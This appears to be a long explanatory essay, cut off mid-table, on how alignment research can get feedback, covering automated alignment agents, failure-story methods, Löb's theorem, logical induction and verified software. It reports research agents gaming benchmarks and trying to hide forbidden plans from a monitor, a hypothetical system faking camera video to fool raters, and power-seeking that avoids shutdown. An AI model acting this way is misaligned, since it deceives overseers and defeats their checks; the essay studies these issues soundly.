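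The alternative is to split a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make more reliably. Some of these would still be difficult, such as judging how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about an ordinary one. No existing method satisfactorily combines answers that are uncertain and depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues propose practising on questions that experts can answer and laypeople can't, which resembles Carlsmith's proposal about string theory and has the same limitation.

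### Ten failures that researchers could measure

Three months later, an Anthropic study was more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to find training methods that make other models behave better. The researchers chose failures that public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) already measure, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about tasks that people judge badly.

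Four of their ten failures concern honesty: deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Two are responses to attacks: giving in to a jailbreak, in which a user disguises a harmful request, and obeying an instruction hidden in a document the model is reading. The other four are power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

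For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

1. An agent read earlier results and wrote a short paper describing a new training method.
2. A monitoring program read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and disqualified it if its mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions had clearly suffered.

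The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. Raising a model from 60 to 90 per cent, for example, closed three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent gained nothing by improving on two benchmarks if it made no progress on the third.

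The agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact.

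The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic's summary makes the difference look especially large for deception, where it reports 85 per cent for the agents and 20 for the humans. The human figure averages six researchers' methods, and elsewhere the summary reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent ahead of the best human one. The comparison may reveal more about feedback than about talent, because only the agents could learn from their failures.

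The benchmarks were the verifier, as Lean is for AlphaProof, but a weaker one, partly because benchmark scores vary a little by chance. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for the failure it addressed.

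A benchmark also covers only some of the situations a model might encounter, so a perfect score on a deception benchmark shows only that the model was honest on those questions. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned to a single benchmark didn't generalise. Using several benchmarks and a hidden one helped, but researchers still had to know which failures to look for.

They don't always know. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic could write those tests because it had seen the failure and was still able to respond. Chen and colleagues list new and very rare failures among the problems their agents can't work on, because nobody has a benchmark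 for such failures.

In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, design training data to improve a stronger one, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. They scored the result with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations and looks for misbehaviour. After about 60 hours the best version had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. Petri also guided the search, so its score was a less independent check than in the main study, where Petri was a separate test. The two models were nearly equal in general ability, with scores of 156 and 158 on an index from Epoch AI, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when a model is far more capable than whoever is aligning it.

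### How alignment compares with other fields

Chen and colleagues studied problems with a score, and Bowkis and colleagues wrote about problems without one, so both could be right. Alignment accordingly needs two rows in a comparison with other fields:

| Field | Feedback from observation or experiment | Another check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Some, from calculating examples | Proof | Steady progress, though some errors lasted for years |
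| Physics | Plenty in most areas | Mathematics shows what a theory predicts, but not whether the prediction is true | Steady progress, slower where experiments are hard |
| Philosophy | Little | Logic shows whether a conclusion follows, but not whether the premises are true | Some progress, with lasting disagreement |
| Alignment of today's models | Plenty | Little in routine use | Rapid progress on failures that benchmarks measure |
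| Alignment of systems more capable than people | None from the decisive system before people rely on it | None that researchers generally accept | Too early to judge |

The fields that progressed steadily all had at least one strong check, though not necessarily experiment. This is only weak evidence that the check caused the progress, partly because many of philosophy's successes are now credited to other subjects, which makes its record look worse than it should. Physics was once part of philosophy, and people stopped calling it philosophy after they learned to test its claims. The questions nobody could settle are still counted as philosophy.

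Alignment also differs from philosophy in that its central question, whether a system more capable than people will do what they intend, is empirical. The system's behavior will show whether it does, but people need to know beforehand.

### Two imagined cases

Suppose researchers could run unlimited experiments on weaker models, but had no way to tell whether the results would carry over to a much more capable system. They test 1,000 training methods and find that 100 always work on the weaker models. Only 10 of those would work on the capable system, and none of the 900 rejected methods would. If the researchers choose at random from the 100, they have a 10 per cent chance of success. That is ten times better than choosing from all 1,000, but more experiments on weaker models can't improve it, because all 100 methods pass every test.

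Real researchers are better off than this, because when a new generation of models arrives, they can see which methods have stopped working and try to understand why. If the methods that still work have something in common, that is evidence about what will work on the next generation. Chen and colleagues' tests on larger models are a small step of this kind. But evidence from past generations is useful only if the change to the decisive system resembles earlier changes. Bowkis and colleagues think researchers can at present test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than people. A system that could recognise a test and behave differently outside it might break the pattern without warning.

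Now suppose that nobody could experiment on any AI system, but researchers had a sound verifier, which would accept a design only if the resulting system would do what its users intend. Researchers could safely learn from rejected designs because they would never build them. They could solve alignment without experiments, provided they could find a design that passed. So alignment researchers mainly lack a way to check whether their answers hold for the systems that matter. An experiment on such a system would provide that check, if people could be sure of surviving a bad result.

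The verifier would be sound but useless if it rejected every design. To be useful, it would have to accept at least some good designs, ideally ones that people could find. Its builders would also have had to specify what users intend and how people and computers behave, most of which they could have learned only from experience. If the verifier checked only a mathematical description of an AI system, its verdict could be wrong wherever the description was, just as Euclid's theorem that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees is wrong for triangles on a globe.

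## What came of doing alignment research by theorem and counterexample?

Some alignment researchers have tried to use mathematics to supply the missing check. They look for counterexamples to proposed training methods, as the pupils in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* do with Euler's formula, or simplify the problem until they can prove theorems about it. They can do both with pen and paper, before anyone builds a dangerous system.

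### Proposals and failure stories

Paul Christiano explains his way of working in *My research methodology* (2021). He thinks of a training method that might produce an aligned system, then looks for a plausible story in which the system strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects the method and tries to design another that avoids the problem. He also rejects methods that would leave developers unable to compete with less careful rivals.

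Suppose the first proposal is a hand-written reward. Programmers give a cleaning robot one point for every piece of litter it puts in the bin, and training favours whatever earns the most points. The robot could earn more points by tipping the bin over and collecting the same litter again. This story is enough to reject the proposal, and it suggests letting people judge the results instead.

In Christiano's version of the human-feedback proposal, an AI system learns to predict what its cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the plan with the highest one. His failure story has four steps:

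1. The system comes to understand the world better than the people who rate the videos.
2. Some plans give it influence in ways that it can predict but people can't see. For example, it might change a configuration file and open a security hole that nobody recognises.
3. It can use that influence to control what the cameras show.
4. A faked video can look better than any real outcome, so the search selects a plan that produces the fake.

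Christiano doesn't know whether or how soon this would happen. He rejects the proposal because he sees no contradiction between the story and what he knows about the world.

The next proposal, iterated amplification, gives the raters AI assistants that point out what the raters would otherwise miss. But the system might have learned from a huge amount of video to infer what code is running on a computer out of view. If the assistants can't learn to do the same, they can't tell the raters what the code is doing.

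Christiano then considered searching only for models of the world that people could understand with help. He imagined this failing because the system simulated every atom and learned nothing about how atoms relate to the things people care about. This time his counterexample was wrong, because no computer can simulate in full detail a world that contains that computer. But he found no flaw in a more modest counterexample, in which the system uses simpler but unfamiliar concepts, so he went back to looking for a better method.

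### When does a story refute a proposal?

Anyone can confirm a counterexample to a claim about numbers by calculating. A failure story is harder to confirm because nobody can specify a whole world. Christiano compares his stories to the rough hard cases that computer scientists use, such as a network of two dense clusters joined by only two links, though he admits that a computer scientist, unlike him, could supply every detail if challenged. He adds detail to a story until he finds a contradiction or becomes convinced that there isn't one.

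Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, asked how Christiano decides when to stop. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't. Shah then offered a story that seems to refute every alignment method, in which the system learns a rule that works in every situation its designers considered but fails in one they overlooked. Christiano asked what the rule was and why its failure would lead the system to kill people, but he agreed that deciding how much detail is enough takes judgement. Shah liked Christiano's approach but doubted he could apply it himself, whereas any competent reader can check a formal proof.

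Even Christiano changed his mind slowly. He remembers that in about 2016 he discussed a hard case for iterated amplification, in which people supervise a translation but know only one of the two languages. In mid-2017 he still thought iterated amplification might work without big changes, but by early 2018 he no longer did.

Christiano doesn't expect a proof that a method that survives this process is safe. At best, he hopes for convincing arguments and some years in which people look for a plausible way it could fail and don't find one. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a method that good at 25 to 50 per cent.

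Christiano takes some encouragement from cryptography, which began with informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret and later replaced them with exact definitions. Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, said the comparison had made him much more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano replied that when practical systems with security proofs fail, theorists could usually have described the attack beforehand, because the proof never covered it. He acknowledged that he might become more pessimistic if he went through the cases one by one.

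### Methods from theoretical computer science

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, compares alignment to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet, so nobody can collect data on it or test a drug against it. He concludes that researchers need every way of producing knowledge they can find, and that his old field is a good place to look.

One of his examples is the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Nobody has settled it, but computer scientists have proved that three families of techniques can't settle it on their own, so a reader can dismiss a proposed solution that uses only those techniques. Shimi thinks the orthogonality thesis does a similar job in alignment. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with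 almost any goal. Researchers can use it to answer a common argument from people new to the subject, that a very capable AI system would do what its users meant because it would understand them. A system can understand a wish without acting on it. However, the three results about P versus NP are theorems, while Bostrom argued for his thesis informally, so the comparison explains how researchers use the thesis but doesn't make it more certain.

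Shimi also discusses the simplex algorithm, which companies use to plan production and transport. It takes exponentially many steps on the worst possible inputs but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the bad inputs are isolated, so a small random change to one nearly always makes it easy. Shimi sees the same pattern of rare exceptions in theorems by Alex Turner and colleagues about power seeking. Turner's group takes a goal and shuffles which outcomes it rewards. In environments with certain symmetries, most of the shuffled goals favour actions that are useful for many purposes, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off.

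Turner and colleagues proved a result about how many goals have this property. As Shimi points out, they didn't prove that developers choose goals at random, and a training process might favour the rare goals that lack it. Somebody would have to study training to find out whether it does.

### Can experiments be trusted without a theory?

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who came from the software industry, argues in an interview with Will Petillo that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without an underlying theory. Someone who watched water cool from 20 °C to 1 °C, for example, would see nothing to suggest that it was about to freeze. Kosoy fears that developers will keep adjusting their expectations after each step and fail to foresee a sudden, dangerous change a few steps later.

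She also thinks alignment is unusually well suited to theory, because an AI system is an algorithm and therefore a mathematical object. Physicists, by contrast, can't make up for missing data about a particle by thinking. Alignment researchers would still need some facts about the world, but she thinks existing science may already supply enough of them.

Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and it assumes that the world is simpler than the agent, whereas real agents are much smaller than the world they live in. Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesianism describes agents that have only a partial description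 of their surroundings. She has shown that it leads to optimal behaviour in certain puzzles where someone else can predict the agent's actions. Eventually she wants a precise definition of an aligned agent, and algorithms that researchers can prove, or have strong reasons to believe, meet it.

Nobody yet knows how to apply such results to deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Kosoy suggests that mathematicians might develop a theory of deep learning, or that researchers might replace it with algorithms they understand or design practical systems by analogy with simple ones that have proofs. She acknowledges that little theory exists so far. Mathematicians have proved that training a neural network is infeasible on arbitrary data, yet it works on text, sound and images. The world must have some regularity that makes it learnable, but nobody can say exactly what it is. People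 discovered by trial and error that neural networks work, which weakens her claim that researchers aren't short of data.

Shah has questioned whether proofs about complicated environments are realistic, because he thinks researchers usually have to choose between proving nothing and proving something from false assumptions. An engineer who had never seen a bridge shake itself apart might leave resonance out of her calculations and "prove" that an unsafe bridge was safe. Kosoy replied that resonance appears in the simplest mathematical models of vibration. If the engineer proves that the bridge withstands every force within certain limits, the proof covers resonance even if she has never heard of it. This is a good answer for dangers that consist of forces, but the proof wouldn't cover rust, so she would still need to know what kinds of things can damage a bridge.

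Shah also argued that a rough method can be better than a perfect one that may not arrive in time. Suppose someone will toss a coin 21 times out of sight, and you must say whether heads or tails came up more often. You could easily build a machine that reports each toss with a 1 per cent chance of error, or try to build a perfect machine, with a 50 per cent chance of finishing it. The rough machine gives the right answer about 97 per cent of the time. If you attempt the perfect one and guess when you fail, you will be right 75 per cent of the time. Kosoy agreed that people might have to compromise under time pressure, but saw no reason to give up on realistic theories so soon. The example favours Shah by assuming that errors are random, but they wouldn't be if a system were trying to mislead its overseers.

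### An agent that can't trust its own proofs

Researchers at MIRI tried to prove that an AI system would remain safe when it rewrote its own code or built a successor. Ordinary confidence wouldn't be enough, because a system might do this very often, and if each change had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining it, a billion changes would almost certainly do so. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A theorem that Martin Löb had published in 1955 was an obstacle to the most straightforward design.

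Let T be a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper on heuristic arguments, a proposed form of reasoning weaker than proof, Christiano and his co-authors put this less formally. They write that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already knows the answer.

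The proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself, which Gödel had shown how to write in arithmetic:

1. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then P".
2. If T proves L, it also proves "if □L, then P", because that is what L means.
3. If T proves L, it also proves □L, because T can check its own proofs.
4. So if T proves L, it proves P. T can carry out lines 2 and 3 itself, so it proves "if □L, then □P".
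5. Now assume that T proves "if □P, then P". Together with line 4, this gives "if □L, then P".
6. But that is L, so T has proved L.
7. T can check this proof, so it proves □L.
8. T combines lines 5 and 7 and proves P.

If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then "if □P, then P" means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore includes Gödel's result that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

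Now suppose an agent takes an action only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't examine the successor's future actions one by one, because a successor that it could predict in every detail would be no cleverer than itself. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
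2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove line 2 only for actions it can already prove safe. If T proved line 2 for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the release of a lethal virus. So the agent can't approve the successor, even though the successor is exactly as trustworthy as the agent.

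The agent could instead approve a successor with a weaker proof system, because T can prove some weaker systems sound. That successor would then have to approve a successor with a still weaker system. An agent that started with 100 levels of trust would run out after 100 generations, each able to prove less than the last. Mathematicians can define infinite hierarchies of systems, but every descent through them also ends after finitely many steps.

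### Partial ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical workarounds. One is an infinite series of proof systems, in which system number n trusts the next system if n isn't the code for a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, every number passes this test, so every system trusts its successor. But the first system can prove that it would contradict itself if every number passed. It therefore proves that some number fails, and so that set theory is inconsistent. Few people would want to build an AI system that was certain of this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say they have only partly addressed the underlying puzzles.

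Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a notion of what a reasoner may assert, with weaker logical rules than usual. This resolves some puzzles in which one agent must accept another's judgement about a particular action. Weaver found it much harder to justify trusting every judgement a successor might make. One of his solutions forbids the successor to act, so that it only helps to prove theorems.

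The difficulty extends beyond agents that search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include self-referring sentences, and offers two weaker logics that avoid this. It also notes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of the affected logics.

A reader of *seeking collaborators*, an invitation to join this research, asked whether anyone needs to solve the problem, since developers might instead fix the top level of a system's learning algorithm and let everything below it become very powerful. This would probably make the proofs easier, but developers would have to ensure that the system couldn't change the fixed part.

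### Probabilities for unproved statements

Löb's theorem concerns proof, and a reasoner that assigns probabilities may be able to avoid it. But standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it gives a theorem a probability of 1 even if nobody has found the proof. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented an algorithm that assigns probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted, and improves those probabilities over time.

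*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, explains the idea mainly through a stock market, which the longer paper also uses. A share in a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the algorithm gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent, anyone can buy or sell shares in it for 50 cents. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses.

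If the digits of π behave as though they were random, about one in ten statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7" is true, including those about digits too distant to compute yet. Suppose a share that pays $1 if such a statement is true kept trading at 20 cents. A trader who sold one share in each statement would collect 20 cents per share and pay out 10 on average, so her profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices for these shares must therefore settle near 10 cents.

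Garrabrant and colleagues proved many useful consequences of the market condition. A logical inductor learns patterns in the truth of statements, often long before it could verify those statements. It learns accurate probabilities for claims about its own current probabilities, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. It also meets a formal definition of trusting its own reasoning.

These theorems mostly describe what happens eventually, and the algorithm's probabilities could be bad for a very long time first. The algorithm can run on a computer in principle but is far too slow to be useful. It also only forms beliefs, so a designer would still have to decide what the agent should want and do. The theorems don't imply that a trained neural network is a logical inductor.

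Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents would keep their properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) turned from agents' beliefs to their actions and sketched proofs that some probabilistic agents would keep theirs. It first considers an agent that chooses its whole plan in advance and whose reward depends only on its outward behaviour. For any plan in which a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron, there is another in which it only pretends to use the iron and then behaves as the rewired robot would. Both plans earn the same reward, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

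Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes one enormous decision and never has to trust a later version of itself. An agent that makes each decision separately can go wrong. Suppose it has to press a green or red button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It earns $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 on average and green $2. It may therefore press red twice and earn $5 instead of $10, so it could gain by modifying itself.

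Demski and colleagues prove their next theorem by assuming that such situations don't arise, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then try more realistic assumptions. In *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later set of research notes, the agent can be somewhat wrong about its own future choices. The error carries over to the conclusion without growing, but the agent is guaranteed to keep its properties only if the error shrinks to zero as it learns.

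### Criticism from practice

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, complained that many alignment researchers were doing theory with little connection to real AI systems. He was sceptical of MIRI's work on decision theory and Christiano's work on heuristic arguments. He pointed out that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often with crude tricks that nobody could justify mathematically, and he expected alignment to progress the same way. He preferred research that used theory to choose a method and then tested it on existing models.

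The comparison with deep learning helps him less than it seems to. Developers could use tricks they couldn't explain because they could measure at once whether a trick worked. Kosoy similarly thinks that companies' practice of adjusting a model until a problem goes away will work until a problem appears that nobody catches in time or that nobody knows how to fix.

Christiano's position is closer to Aschenbrenner's. He wrote in 2021 that even if he found a very good method on paper, the practical work would probably take orders of magnitude more resources than the theory. He also thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. He starts with theory because he can invent and reject methods faster on paper.

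In December 2022 Christiano discussed feedback with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour thought researchers would struggle to get feedback because ideas such as "alignment" and "intelligence" are too abstract to break into testable parts. He also expected AI systems to change how they store information once they could use tools and keep notes on the internet, which might defeat methods for inspecting their internals.

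Christiano replied that researchers could almost certainly study systems that cheat to earn reward, and measure whether a remedy worked. If systems that deceive their trainers became a problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study those in the laboratory too. He added that researchers can choose methods they are able to test. If a method requires people to understand a model's internals, researchers can test whether people understand the internals of a harmless model. If researchers worry that training will teach a model to hide forbidden thoughts, they can train a weak model that way and check whether it does.

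Alfour then described an AI system that plans one day ahead. Its supervisors, people and another AI system, can judge plans of that length. The planner learns to plan years ahead and proposes a disastrous plan, which the supervisors approve. Christiano asked how the planner had gained this ability and why the supervising AI, trained on the same data, hadn't. Alfour suggested that the planner might discover new ways of thinking by acting in the world, but Christiano still saw no reason why this would help only the planner or make it want to kill everyone. Alfour's story failed the test that Christiano applies to his own failure stories, but that doesn't show that every such story would fail.

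### Where the theoretical programmes stand

MIRI has moved from mathematical research towards public outreach and policy because, according to Kosoy, its leaders think too little time remains to develop a theory. When she spoke to Petillo, she expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, and she said any time gained through regulation would be best spent on theory. Her case for theory is much weaker if little time remains.

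Work on self-trusting agents continues on a small scale. Demski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their theorems have "a long way to go" before they offer significant practical advice. Kosoy told Petillo that her research and MIRI's had little contact with experiments. She hoped to set up an experimental group to work closely with her, but hadn't yet started one. She thought the main bottleneck was a shortage of theorists.

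## How far has proof been extended to software and neural networks?

Kosoy's and MIRI's theorems are about idealised agents, but other researchers have proved theorems about software that people run. Such a proof requires a specification and a mathematical model of what each instruction does, and it shows that the program meets the specification on every input, including inputs that nobody thought to test.

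### A kernel with a proof

The kernel of an operating system has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can corrupt every other program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a machine-checked proof for a small kernel of that name, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They described the kernel at three levels:

1. An abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel should do, but not how.
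2. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms.
3. The C program is what runs.

The proof shows that the executable specification allows everything the C program can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the executable one can do. Many properties of the C code can therefore be proved from the short abstract specification, such as that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in a loop. The proof allows the programs running on top of the kernel to do anything, including attack it, so a proof about a small program can hold however badly the unproved programs around it behave.

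Most of the work went into invariants, which are statements that every operation must keep true. For example, if the kernel keeps a list in which each entry points to the next and the previous one, no operation may leave those pointers mismatched. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants and had to show that every operation in the kernel preserves each one, which is why the proof is so much longer than the program.

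The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, including nine on tools and methods that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would need almost 700 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the length.

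The verification revealed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and a version for another processor. The earlier stage, which compared the two specifications, led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them because of bugs in the algorithms or design.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C as verified. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel were correct. The team later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs. According to the blog microkerneldude, this removes the risk that the compiler is faulty or interprets C differently from the proof. The seL4 project claims the highest level of assurance of any operating-system kernel, but users still have to assume that the hardware is correct.

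Anyone relying on the proof also has to trust the specification. Klein and colleagues accept a cynic's objection that a verified program has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains", but point out that the abstract specification is a third of the length of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so it is easier to check.

### Where the remaining faults were

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) provides an unusually good test of how much such proofs help. It describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. Yang and colleagues compiled every program with several compilers, including CompCert, and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output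 differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year project that reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced a program that gave wrong answers. At first this included CompCert, a compiler that has been partly proved correct. One test function checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the program CompCert produced evaluated it as false. This bug and five like it were in the part of CompCert that reads the source code, which the proof didn't cover. In response, Leroy extended the proof to more of that part.

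Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out the limit on the size of a number in one type of instruction, so CompCert produced numbers that didn't fit. The proof was valid, but it relied on a model that didn't quite match the real processor.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation stages, though they found bugs in those stages of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they couldn't find a wrong answer, despite using about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence because their testing tool often found faults in the other compilers within hours.

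The pattern was similar in distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
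| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 |
| Tools used to run the verification | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The proved part of one system, Verdi, relied on unproved code to deliver requests from the network. The programmers had assumed that a single read would always return a whole request, and the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. In another system, Chapar, the proof assumed a reliable network, but the server sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Two of the three bugs in the verification tools were arguably worse, because they could allow an incorrect program to pass.

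Fonseca and colleagues caution that these were research prototypes and that three systems are a small sample. They also found that mature distributed systems without proofs have many bugs in their protocols, so the proofs seem to have removed that whole class of bugs. The remaining bugs lay at the boundary between what had been proved and what had not, in code only a few hundred lines long. They built a testing tool for that code, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs the proofs had missed.

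### What Rice's theorem rules out

None of these proofs conflicts with Rice's theorem, which people sometimes cite as a reason why nobody can verify software. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice considered properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. He proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can take any program whatsoever and always decide correctly whether it has the property. The argument runs as follows:

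1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a certain file.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program that runs P in a simulation, where it can't touch the real file, and deletes the file once P finishes.
3. The new program deletes the file only if P finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

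The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, such as that one that prints "hello" and stops will never delete a file. A verifier can also be useful if it sometimes answers "don't know", because programmers can then rewrite the program until a proof succeeds. Klein and colleagues designed seL4 to be easy to verify. For example, they kept interrupts off most of the time so that the proof had fewer possible orders of events to cover.

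Rice's theorem is even less of an obstacle for a single pass through a neural network, which is a fixed number of calculations and always finishes. A computer could in principle try every input, but the difficulty is the amount of computation required. For an image classifier that takes 150,528 whole numbers, each from 0 to 255, the number of possible inputs is more than 360,000 digits long. An AI agent that runs a network repeatedly and writes its own notes and programs is closer to the arbitrary programs in Rice's theorem, though its designers can still restrict it to make proofs possible.

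### Proving something about two neurons

Verification tools cover all those inputs at once by calculating with ranges of numbers. For example, suppose a network has one input, x, which can be anything from 0 to 2, and two neurons of a common type called ReLU. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0. Neuron A applies this rule to 2x − 1 and neuron B applies it to x. The output is A − B, and the aim is to prove that it never exceeds 2.

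1. Since x is between 0 and 2, 2x − 1 is between −1 and 3, so A is between 0 and 3.
2. B is between 0 and 2.
3. The output is therefore at most 3 − 0 = 3.

This is true but too weak, because the calculation does not account for both neurons receiving the same input. A is 3 only when x is 2, and then B is also 2, so the output is 1.

One solution is to split the range. If x is between 0 and 1, A is at most 1 and B is at least 0, so the output is at most 1. If x is between 1 and 2, A is at most 3 and B is at least 1, so the output is at most 2. The two cases cover every input, so together they prove the property.

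Another way to tighten the bounds is to keep track of formulas instead of just numbers. When x is between 0 and 2, A is at most 1.5x and B is exactly x, so the output is at most 1.5x − x = 0.5x, which is never more than 1. This is the best possible bound, and it needed no splitting. The best tools use formulas like these and split into cases when the bounds are too loose.

Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could require up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Good bounds usually remove the need to check most of them. But in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a tool called Reluplex and showed that, in the worst case, verifying these networks is as hard as solving large logic puzzles.

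Reluplex adapted the simplex algorithm to ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues tried it on 45 networks developed for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set by training. Each took five facts about the two aircraft, such as the distance between them, scored five possible instructions, and recommended the one with the lowest score. One property to be proved was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a certain limit when the approaching aircraft is distant and much slower. Proofs took from seconds to days, and some didn't finish.

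### The 2026 competition

Those networks are now an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of the 13 tools solved all 186 aircraft problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved 139 of the properties and found inputs that violate the other 47. Either result counts as solving the problem, so a perfect score doesn't mean that the networks behave as intended.

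The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. More than a third of its answers were counterexamples. Its results varied a lot between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
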